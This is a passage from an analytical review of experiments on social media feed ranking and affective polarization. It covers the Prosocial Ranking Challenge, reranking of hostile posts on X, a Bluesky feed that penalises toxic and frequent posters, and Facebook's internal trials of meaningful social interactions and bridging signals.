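The main analysis combined all five feeds and compared them with the control group. The researchers measured affective polarization with an index of feeling-thermometer ratings and people's comfort with having friends from each party.

| Outcome, all five feeds combined | Effect (SD) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | ±0.024 |
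| Experience on the platforms | −0.038 | ±0.024 |
| Trust in other people | +0.062 | ±0.057 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | ±0.037 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | ±0.035 |
| Belief that the other side supports violence | +0.018 | ±0.053 |
| Empathy with the other side | +0.012 | ±0.055 |
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.024 | ±0.090 |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. The effect on polarization is about the same size as in Levy's subscription experiment.

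The thermometer gap between the parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by about 1.5. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term in the United States, so Stray and colleagues conclude that the feeds reversed two and a half years of growth. But the margin of error is slightly larger than the 1.5-degree estimate, so this result alone isn't significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

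About half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and about half from people feeling warmer towards the other party. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. Someone who wants the parties to get on better may not count people feeling cooler towards their own party as progress.

The polarization result could also be due to chance. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, registered ten main outcomes before the experiment. If none of them had really changed, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of at least one result as strong as the polarization one. However, four of the five feeds were designed to reduce polarization, so the researchers didn't pick that outcome afterwards. All five estimates were in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results because every feed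 was compared with the same control group.

The decline in user experience is the survey result least likely to be due to chance, and it would remain significant even after a strict correction for testing ten outcomes. The user experience index measures whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world.

Stray and colleagues count three of the ten outcomes as changed: polarization, user experience and time on the platforms. This count is generous, because they had merged two of the registered outcomes into the single experience index and had registered time as a total across the three platforms, and that total did not change significantly. Trust in other people was a secondary outcome.

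It is surprising that knowledge didn't improve, since one feed added reliable news. But the test was narrow. Each survey asked which of five recent headlines were true, and the researchers had altered two or three of them. Scores fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats and rose slightly among Democrats. The fall could be a real harm, but the researchers made two dozen such comparisons between groups, so the finding needs another test.

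Many participants also stopped answering the surveys, with responses falling from 5,700 in the second to 3,739 in the last. About 5,000 of the 9,386 participants completed at least one of these two surveys, and the polarization estimate is based on their answers. People with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group, so dropouts probably didn't produce the result. But those who stayed may have been unusually patient with their feeds.

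The paper reports a single average over the two later surveys, so readers can't tell whether the effect was growing or fading. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers' post about the results, calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". It contrasts them with one-off exercises such as watching an advert or taking a quiz, which narrow the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees before wearing off. A platform can keep an algorithm running, but these data don't show that the benefit would grow over time.

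### Did some feeds work better than others?

In the table, bold figures are significant at the 5 per cent level. Time is in minutes per day.

| | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
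| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The organisers acknowledge that they can't statistically distinguish the effects of the five feeds, so the results don't show that two reduce polarization and three don't. Each feed had only about 1,400 people, too few to measure such small effects well. If all five had the same true effect of 0.027 standard deviations, one or two would typically reach significance, which is close to what happened.

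This matters most for Diverse Approval. Its estimated effect was the smallest, but the margin of error ranges from a slight increase in polarization to a reduction as large as that of Add News. The result is disappointing for supporters of ranking by cross-group approval, but it does not refute their approach.

Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting outrage may matter as well as promoting constructive posts, because of the two Jigsaw feeds, only the one that did both had a significant effect. This is plausible, but here too the difference between the feeds could easily be due to chance.

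Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the largest decline in user experience. A news story can make an opponent seem more reasonable and still be unpleasant to read. The organisers note that they didn't test the feeds on users and improve them before the experiment, as a company would. Better versions might avoid some of the annoyance. If they didn't, a platform would have to choose between lower hostility and a better user-reported experience. The feed that demoted toxic posts had no significant effect on experience, so it seems safer to develop further.

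### More time on X, less on Facebook

Daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7 per cent) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (about 11 per cent) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11 per cent) on X, counting only use on participants' computers. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2 per cent, which could be chance.

Stray and colleagues present these as averages for all five feeds, but their supplement gives almost exactly the same figures for the two Jigsaw feeds alone. A simple average of the five feeds would be −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and only +0.13 for X. The discrepancy probably comes from how the calculation handles start dates. It compares people on the same date who are also the same number of days past their feed's start, and it assigns the control group the September start date. This left almost nobody to compare with people on the three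 feeds that began in October. The polarization estimate uses a different method and doesn't have this problem.

The study's main commercial argument is based on the rise on X. Every algorithm a platform could use has some effect on society and some effect on the business. An algorithm is on what economists call the *Pareto frontier* if no other could improve one effect without making the other worse. If X's own algorithm were already there, a feed that reduced polarization would also reduce the time users spent on X. The feed that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones instead raised that time by 16 per cent. Stray and colleagues infer that not all platforms are on the frontier, so at least one could do better for society without losing business.

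The inference is reasonable as a warning against assuming that every improvement must be expensive, but it has some gaps as evidence about X. The researchers changed all three platforms at once and measured each person's polarization only once per survey, so nobody knows whether the changes to X reduced it. When they left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the effect fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. We would expect this if X mattered most, but it could also be chance, since the remaining sample was only about half as large.

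Users may also have spent some of the extra minutes on X instead of on Facebook and Reddit. If they moved to X because their other two feeds had become less interesting, X would gain less from changing its feed alone. Researchers could test this by altering one platform at a time.

Companies also care more about retention than about minutes. The registration included a measure of retention, the share of people still using each platform in the fifth month, but the paper on the results reports only time and engagement. On Facebook, the loss of time was 7 per cent, which a company is unlikely to ignore and which is much the trade-off that critics of such changes would predict.

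Nobody has a tested explanation for the difference between platforms. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. The result for Diverse Approval fits that guess poorly, because this feed reduced time on X by 17 per cent. The loss of familiar political posts can't fully explain that drop, because Challenging Stereotypes also replaced them and time on X rose.

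### What might happen on a whole platform

Stray and colleagues expect that polarization would fall more if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, people influence one another, and those who post content respond to what an algorithm promotes.

The study's own data best support the point about phones. More than half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. Yet among those with recorded Facebook use, half spent less than 2.6 minutes a day on it in the browser before the new ranking began. The typical figures for X and Reddit were under a minute. So the experiment changed only a small part of what most participants saw. But more exposure doesn't guarantee a larger effect. Facebook's own election experiment could reach people on their phones and still didn't detectably change polarization. The challenge's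 organisers think the results differed because Facebook's experiment showed people more posts from other sources without favouring constructive ones.

The second reason is that people who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, so their friends see fewer too. In an experiment with a few thousand scattered participants, nearly all of the participants' friends still have the old feed. *Why Small Experimental Effects of Social Media Use* makes the same argument about studies that pay people to quit social media. Each participant leaves while everyone around them stays, so these studies can't measure what would happen if a large part of the population changed at once.

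Ranking could have an even bigger effect through its influence on creators. Clementson (2026), like Ovadya, argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone can read. The experiment reached too few people to have this effect.

For the same reason, nobody had an incentive to write "bridging-bait" for the classifiers, such as an attack presented as a moving personal story. Users might also leave if the feed kept making their experience worse. Creators' responses could therefore strengthen or weaken the effect, and the experiment provides no way to estimate which.

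Cunningham (2023) cites a rise in American affective polarization of 1.1 standard deviations. The combined effect of the five feeds is about a fortieth of that, although standard deviations from different surveys aren't strictly comparable. Even an effect ten times as large would leave most of the rise in place, and the experiment gives no reason to expect one anywhere near that large.

Stray has since helped build MySky, a feed that people can choose to use on the social network Bluesky. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces the feed, which grew partly out of the Challenge. MySky ranks posts partly by whether they seem constructive, and users can adjust the ranking. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). MySky works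 on phones and could show whether people keep using such a feed when nobody pays them. But because its users chose it, comparing them with other Bluesky users wouldn't show how the feed affects their attitudes. To measure that, the team would have to randomly assign some MySky users to a version without the constructiveness score.

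## Feed experiments on X and Bluesky

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured the average effect of five very different feeds, so it couldn't show which kinds of post make people dislike the other party. Two smaller experiments in the same election year tested narrower ideas, and neither needed the platform to change its own algorithm. One moved a single kind of hostile post up or down in X users' feeds. The other tested a Bluesky feed meant to stop a few extreme users from dominating the conversation.

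### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank X's "For You" feed for 1,256 Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). They admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5 per cent political posts. The experiment lasted ten days, and they left every feed unchanged for the first three.

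A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

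A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. An insult aimed at a senator might express only one. A post would probably reach four if it called the other party's voters traitors, told readers not to befriend them, rejected any compromise with them and urged a governor to ignore a court ruling in their favour. During the first three days, 10.6 per cent of the posts people viewed were hostile.

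The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts so far down that the treated group saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that fitted the reader's own politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. The extension took these posts from other participants' feeds because it had no access to all the posts on X.

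| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Like rate, control and treated | 4.96% and 4.15% | 4.48% and 5.46% |
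| Repost rate, control and treated | 0.74% and 0.46% | 0.52% and 1.07% |
| Sessions per day, control and treated | 1.53 and 1.49 | 1.65 and 1.53 |

Each day-after result is only just significant on its own, but two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, results this strong in both experiments would occur by chance about once in 3,000 attempts. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years' growth in hostility between American partisans. They asked participants about their hostility the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

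The ratings given inside the feed need more caution. In the first experiment, the control group answered shortly after seeing a hostile post, while the treated group answered where that post would have been. Part of the difference in anger is therefore a reaction to the post itself. When the researchers later asked about emotions over the whole week on social media, they found no significant differences. The feed never affected how calm or excited people felt.

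Facebook's 2020 election experiment detected no change in attitudes, but it selected posts by who wrote them, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected them by what they expressed. This difference probably matters a good deal. Political posts also made up about a third of those in the X study, a far larger share than on Facebook, so there was much more hostility to remove.

None of the engagement differences was significant, and neither were changes in time spent, replies or new posts. Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect would be small, but their figures are consistent with one large enough for a company to notice. People shown fewer hostile posts had a like rate 16 per cent lower than the control group's and a repost rate 38 per cent lower, and adding hostile posts was associated with higher rates of both. This pattern is consistent with hostility attracting engagement, but the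 study was too small to establish whether it does.

In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a feed ranked by engagement promotes hostility mainly because it promotes political posts, and a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones without losing much engagement.

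### Ranking by a chosen value

The classifier came from earlier work by Jia and colleagues on *societal objective functions*. Their method uses a language model to recognise in posts a concept that social scientists have already defined and measured, and makes that concept part of the ranking objective. For example, a platform could give antidemocratic hostility a negative weight in its value formula, alongside the weight on predicted likes. According to Piccardi and colleagues, the classifier matched trained raters about as well as the raters matched each other, and using it reduced polarization in a laboratory test with a fixed feed.

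Engineers can borrow a definition from social science instead of inventing one, but somebody still has to choose the concept. Few people will defend partisan violence, but partisans argue about whether a post shows "biased judgement of politicised facts".

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose which values their feed ranking amplifies or dampens. The values come from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which describes 19 basic human values. Some of these support each other, while others, such as achievement and caring, conflict. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the ranking uses the weights the user has given those values.

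Ranking by so many values at once could easily produce a feed with no recognisable character, so the researchers tested whether people could recognise their own settings. In the first experiment, the researchers set the weights for 141 people from a questionnaire about personal values. In the second, 250 people adjusted the controls themselves and watched the feed change. Everyone then saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by their values, and had to say which was which.

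People could tell the two apart, but less reliably when they had combined several values. This decline levelled off as people added more values. A platform that offered such controls might do better with a handful than with 19.

Across 188 value-ranked feeds, the order of posts had almost no correlation with X's order (average Kendall's tau of 0.06). This measure compares every pair of posts and is 1 if both rankings order every pair the same way, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 for a random shuffle. A value of 0.06 means that about 53 per cent of pairs kept their order. X's ranking therefore hardly reflected the values these users had picked.

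People may recognise a feed without wanting to use it, and nobody in these experiments used one for a week. The method also serves reflective preference more than bridging. Schwartz's list of values includes dominance, so a user could choose values that make their feed more combative.

### A feed that gives extreme users less weight

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three complete feeds rather than only reranking posts. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Participants had to log in twice a day, interact with posts at least three times a week and complete a weekly survey.

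The *reverse-chronological feed* was the control. The *engagement feed* started with the most popular posts of the past day and week, then chose the ones most similar to posts the person had liked before. The *diversified extremity feed* used the same starting point but adjusted the scores of posts about politics and social issues:

adjustment = α × P(toxic) + β × P(constructive) + γ × (1 if the author is a "super poster", otherwise 0)

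The toxicity and constructiveness scores came from the same Google software that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used. The researchers defined a super poster as someone who posts more than five times within 24 hours, a threshold chosen to capture the most active 1 per cent of users. The penalty applied once someone passed it, and the count reset each day.

Despite its name, the feed doesn't measure how extreme anyone's politics are. It uses rudeness and frequent posting as proxies, so a court reporter who posts ten sober updates in a day loses rank, while someone who politely posts one extreme opinion a day doesn't. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady describes the aim as giving users a more equal voice, without "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That seems inconsistent with a formula that penalises toxic posts.

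Brady and colleagues first called the feed "representative". They changed the name after reviewers objected that it might still misrepresent the topics people discuss or the balance between left and right.

The adjustment can also be small. In a pilot, the researchers multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a factor ranging from 0.965 for a purely toxic post to 1.02 for a purely constructive one. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes scored the same as a purely constructive one with about 690. Even so, 2.8 per cent of the pilot feed's top posts were toxic, compared with 4.3 per cent when the researchers ranked by likes alone.

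### What the three feeds showed people

The chronological feed closely matched the mix of posts on Bluesky as a whole. The engagement feed contained far more material about political groups, morality and emotion, and more toxic posts. The largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, at roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight gives 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election, so the 80 per cent may apply only to outrage.

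The diversified extremity feed fell between the other two. It had less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, but it still overrepresented charged content compared with what people wrote on Bluesky. Chronological order would work better if the only goal were for the feed to reflect the platform.

Popular posts from strangers caused much of the toxicity. At the peak, 15.8 per cent of posts from accounts the user didn't follow were toxic, compared with 10 per cent from followed accounts, and this pattern appeared in every week of the study. A platform might therefore reduce toxicity by recommending fewer posts from strangers, without a new scoring formula.

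The diversified extremity feed contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded such content. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, about a tenth of the posts that the software classed as constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically by ending a reasoned argument with an angry line, and the engagement feed favoured outrage. Second, super posters wrote more constructive posts than other users on average, as well as more toxic ones, so penalising them removed some of the constructive content.

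Any value formula with several terms can produce a feed that nobody intended, even when each term looks sensible on its own.

### What people believed about everyone else

People judge what is normal partly from what they see, so a distorted feed could mislead them about other users. To test this, the researchers asked participants each week what percentage of Bluesky posts were political, toxic or emotional. They compared the guesses with a daily sample of about 100,000 posts.

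On a scale from −50 to 50, participants also rated how acceptable other users would find posting toxic political content. The researchers compared these ratings with participants' own views. The table shows the average error for each feed before the election, adjusted for how often people logged in. Positive numbers mean people overestimated other users' acceptance.

| | Chronological | Engagement | Diversified extremity |
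|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are political | +36.6 | +33.4 | +33.3 |
| Share of posts that are toxic | +32.8 | +29.0 | +30.5 |
| Share of posts that lean Democratic | +9.5 | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Share of posts that are emotional | −11.6 | −12.7 | −12.3 |
| How acceptable others find toxic posts | +2.1 | −3.2 | +0.3 |

Everyone was far off in estimating how many posts were toxic. The true figure was about 6 per cent, but people with the chronological feed put it near 40 per cent, even though their own feed was close to a fair sample. An accurate picture is evidently not enough to give people accurate beliefs. They may have formed their impressions from the news or other platforms, or their idea of "toxic" may be broader than the software's definition.

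People with the engagement feed saw more toxic and political posts, yet gave lower estimates of how many there were. Before the election, this made their estimates slightly more accurate, because everyone's estimates were far too high. The paper's supplement describes a combined version of these results as a loss of accuracy, which seems backwards, because a lower number on its scale mostly means a smaller overestimate. After the election, the difference largely disappeared.

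The engagement feed did worse on the last row. Its users underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. Brady suggests in Kellogg Insight that people see the fights that toxic posts set off and conclude that most users disapprove. These users' own tolerance of toxic posts was about four points lower than the chronological group's, so a simpler explanation may be that they assumed others felt as they did.

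Users of the diversified extremity feed came closest to the truth here. Before the election, they rated other people's tolerance 3.4 points higher than the engagement group did, a significant difference. Afterwards the gap was 3.1 points, which was not quite significant. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, and the researchers didn't correct their main tests for the number of outcomes. It also isn't obvious that correcting this misperception would improve political discussion, because it means persuading people that others mind toxic posts less than they had thought.

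The engagement feed also made people think that partisans dislike each other more, particularly after the election, according to Northwestern University. The first plan for the study included participants' own hostility as a main outcome, but reviewers warned that the groups were too small to detect a realistic effect. Brady and colleagues made perceived hostility a main outcome instead and kept participants' own hostility as an exploratory measure. The three feeds made no detectable difference to how extreme people's views were on issues such as abortion and gun control.

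An earlier preprint on the same question, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, reports four studies on a simulated social network, with 7,295 participants in total. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were. They also became more willing to write such posts themselves. A bridging algorithm reduced this material, but its users underestimated how common some of it was.

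If a feed hides most of the anger about a new law, its readers may feel warmer towards their opponents but fail to realise how many people object to the law. This is a problem for bridging, which is supposed to build understanding between groups, because understanding includes knowing how strongly the other side feels. A platform could show the approved posts alongside a plain summary of how opinion divides, as Polis does for public consultations.

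### Did people like the calmer feed?

After the election, people with the diversified extremity feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. The survey asked how much they agreed with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky". Brady argues that the supposed trade-off between a civil feed and an enjoyable one "may be overstated". The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives some reason for caution, because its feeds made people's experience slightly worse. However, it compared its feeds with the platforms' own algorithms, not with one built by academics.

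The study required everyone to log in twice a day, which makes its data on use less informative, because people who found their feed dull still had a reason to keep opening it. Weekly logins hardly differed between the engagement and diversified extremity feeds, with a margin of error of about two and a half logins either way. Dropout rates ranged from 17.2 per cent for the diversified extremity feed to 21.8 per cent for the chronological one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

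The feeds also had little detectable effect on what people liked, shared or posted. Interactions with charged content were so rare that, for most types, the study could rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50 to 70 per cent or a doubling. It could have missed smaller effects that would matter to a platform.

### What Bluesky's open feeds make possible

Bluesky lets anyone build a *custom feed*. The developer's software receives a live stream of every public post, selects and ranks posts for each user, and sends the list back for Bluesky to display. Users can subscribe to any of these feeds and make one their default. Researchers who want to test a ranking objective can therefore write the whole algorithm themselves.

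On X, outsiders have far fewer options. They can assign people to one of the feeds the company already offers, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did for seven weeks in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They can also alter the page in a browser, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but then they work mostly with posts that X has already selected. Nor can they easily find out what everybody on the platform is writing. Brady and colleagues needed Bluesky's public stream to show how far each feed departed from what people were actually posting.

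An important advantage of the extension is that it compares the new ranking with the feed people actually use, whereas the engagement feed on Bluesky was the researchers' own imitation. A large platform trains its models on far more data, and its feed might be more or less hostile than theirs. The X experiment also both increased and decreased a single ingredient, so the cause of the effect is fairly clear. The Bluesky feed combined three adjustments, so it is impossible to tell whether penalising toxicity, penalising frequent posters or rewarding constructive posts accounted for most of the effect.

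Bluesky was an unusual place to run a study in late 2024. Its users lean left, and the number of posts grew more than tenfold between August and December as people left X. Accounts created from September onwards expressed somewhat more outrage than older ones. All three groups experienced these changes, so the comparison between feeds is still fair, but the size of the effects might differ on a larger or more settled platform.

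The two methods would work well together. Researchers could turn Piccardi and colleagues' classifier into a Bluesky feed, give it to a random half of a few thousand volunteers for six months and measure how warmly the volunteers felt towards the other party. A second group could get a feed with only the penalty for frequent posters.

It is unclear whether many people would choose such a feed without being paid. Bluesky users start with a chronological feed of the accounts they follow and have to find and add any others. They can choose from many thousands of custom feeds, but most of these cover a topic or collect popular posts and aren't designed to reduce hostility.

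MySky's roughly 60,000 users give some idea of the demand for custom feeds. They equal less than 1 per cent of the 9 million accounts that Bluesky already had in September 2024. The share of active users who choose some custom feed could be much higher, because many of those accounts may be inactive and other feeds have their own users. But an audience as small as MySky's gives authors little reason to write differently, as Ovadya expected.

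Brady and colleagues promised participants that they could keep their assigned feed after the study. Counting how many in each group still used it six months later would be a better test of demand than asking whether they had enjoyed it.

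## Why platforms have not replaced engagement: Facebook's trials and industry accounts

Outside researchers can build and test a new feed, but only a platform can give it to all its users. Facebook has tried several alternatives, and its decisions are unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked thousands of internal pages in 2021 and other staff have talked to newspapers. The record is probably lopsided, because people have more reason to leak decisions they disagreed with than changes that went smoothly.

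### The 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts from friends and family and less content made by professionals. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive, found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service.

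The new objective, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave a post points for the responses it produced. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how closely the poster and the responder were connected.

Suppose a holiday photo gets 200 likes and 10 significant comments, while a political post gets 50 likes, 40 angry reactions and 40 significant comments. Before the multipliers, the photo earns 500 points and the political post 1,450. The formula gave an angry comment the same weight as a kind one. Despite its name, MSI was still a measure of engagement, with more weight on comments and less on time spent.

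In tests that August, time on Facebook fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. There was much less evidence of the promised benefit to users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked test in which 0.5 per cent more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. But Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months. In other surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

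The change also affected what people wrote. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 per cent because of the new algorithm. An ordinary A/B test misses such responses. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) found that a 2018 Facebook update increased engagement with news that matched users' views and favoured unreliable mainstream outlets over reliable ones.

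In a memo defending the change, Facebook pointed out that American polarization began rising decades before social media, and that it has fallen in several countries where social media use is high. This is a good reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization in general, but it doesn't address the parties' narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded attacks.

Facebook's data scientists focused on "downstream MSI", a term in the ranking formula that favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares as they were reshared. Early tests showed that reducing it limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for political and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

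A leaked, undated Facebook plan gives a practical reason for covering all posts. The software that identified political content missed much of it in many of the countries the company considered most at risk. The team planned to measure misinformation and inflammatory content, but also "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

In 2021, Facebook went further for political posts and stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote them. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, report that visits to Facebook fell by 0.18 per cent and angry reactions to political posts by more than half. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined. The loss of visits is about six times the gain Meta later reported from ranking videos by intent to return. So Facebook sometimes accepted a measurable loss of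 visits, although political posts are only a small part of what most people see there.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Unlike "Do you want to see more of this?", this question is about a post's effect on other people. The answers could therefore identify posts that users enjoyed but thought were harmful, which the stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit could not do.

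Users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way, and demoted those posts. The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

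Roose and colleagues give no figures for either effect, so outsiders can't compare the improvement Facebook turned down with the visits it would have lost. In this case, the company seems to have required that sessions not fall. Under such a rule, a survey term can grow only until it starts to reduce visits, even if users' answers would keep improving beyond that point. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never makes or rejects a feed change solely because of time spent.

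The survey may also have been less independent than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook already had a view about what to demote and used the survey partly to justify it.

After the November 2020 election, Facebook briefly gave more weight to its internal quality scores for news publishers. This made CNN and National Public Radio more visible and the partisan pages Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but a senior executive said the company had never planned to make the change permanent. The effect on the time users spent on Facebook was unclear.

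### Rewarding posts that different people like

Facebook also studied an early form of bridging. In a 2020 analysis described by Cunningham and colleagues, it found that comments that politically diverse people engaged with were of higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language, than comments that appealed to one side. According to Nieman Lab, comments with positive responses from diverse audiences were also much less likely to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

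This is good evidence that diverse approval can identify better comments, but it doesn't show what happens to users when a platform ranks by diverse approval. Neither the effect on retention nor Facebook's decision is public. *Bridging Systems* mentions other leaked experiments on "diverse positive motifs", or patterns of friendly interaction between unlike people, but gives no results for them.

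More is known about a proposal called "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Someone who reacts to 1,500 posts gives an engagement model a hundred times as many signals as someone who reacts to 15, and Facebook's most active users were far more partisan than average. The proposal would therefore have given people in the political middle more influence. It resembles the penalty for frequent posters in the Bluesky experiment, but would have limited the influence of people who respond to posts frequently.

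*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, objected to the change using the example of a hypothetical Girl Scout troop that shared a lot of posts to sell cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the change with its weight cut by 80 per cent. If the original would have halved a post's score, the weakened version would have lowered it by a tenth. Facebook also adopted a weakened version of a plan to promote news stories that appealed to a broad range of users. The measured effects of both changes remain unpublished.

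In the later paper *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging to data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version raised the quality of the sites at the top of the ranking, but it could also demote links about controversial topics, which might have made a full launch difficult. A company could avoid this side effect by ranking posts on abortion, for example, only against other posts on abortion, and deciding separately how much of the feed the topic should get.

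### What staff from other platforms reported

The workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper is a useful check on whether Facebook's experience is unusual. Its 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms and former employees of another. They talked off the record for a day, and Cunningham and colleagues then matched their conclusions with whatever evidence was public.

They agreed that adding other signals can keep more users than ranking by engagement alone. *Quality scores*, which rate a post the same way for every viewer on things like clickbait, spam and copied content, are the best supported of these signals. Actions that take effort, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, also tend to predict retention better than quick ones do.

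Surveys are also common, and five of the seven platforms already use predicted survey answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. When Facebook predicted dislikes using data from a button for dismissing posts, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

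Posts with high quality scores often get less engagement, so it may seem odd that promoting them helps retention. Cunningham explains this with a formula for a post's expected contribution to retention:

expected retention = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] / (1 − γ²)

Here e is predicted engagement and q is quality, both in standard deviations from the average. ρₑ and ρ_q are their correlations with retention, and γ is their correlation with each other. The formula assumes that engagement, quality and retention follow a joint normal distribution.

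Suppose ρₑ is 0.3, ρ_q is 0 and γ is −0.3. Engagement then gets a weight of 0.33 and quality a weight of 0.10, even though quality alone is uncorrelated with retention. If two posts are equally engaging, the higher-quality one is more likely to bring people back, because the other probably got some of its clicks through a misleading headline. A company that cares only about retention should therefore still reward quality.

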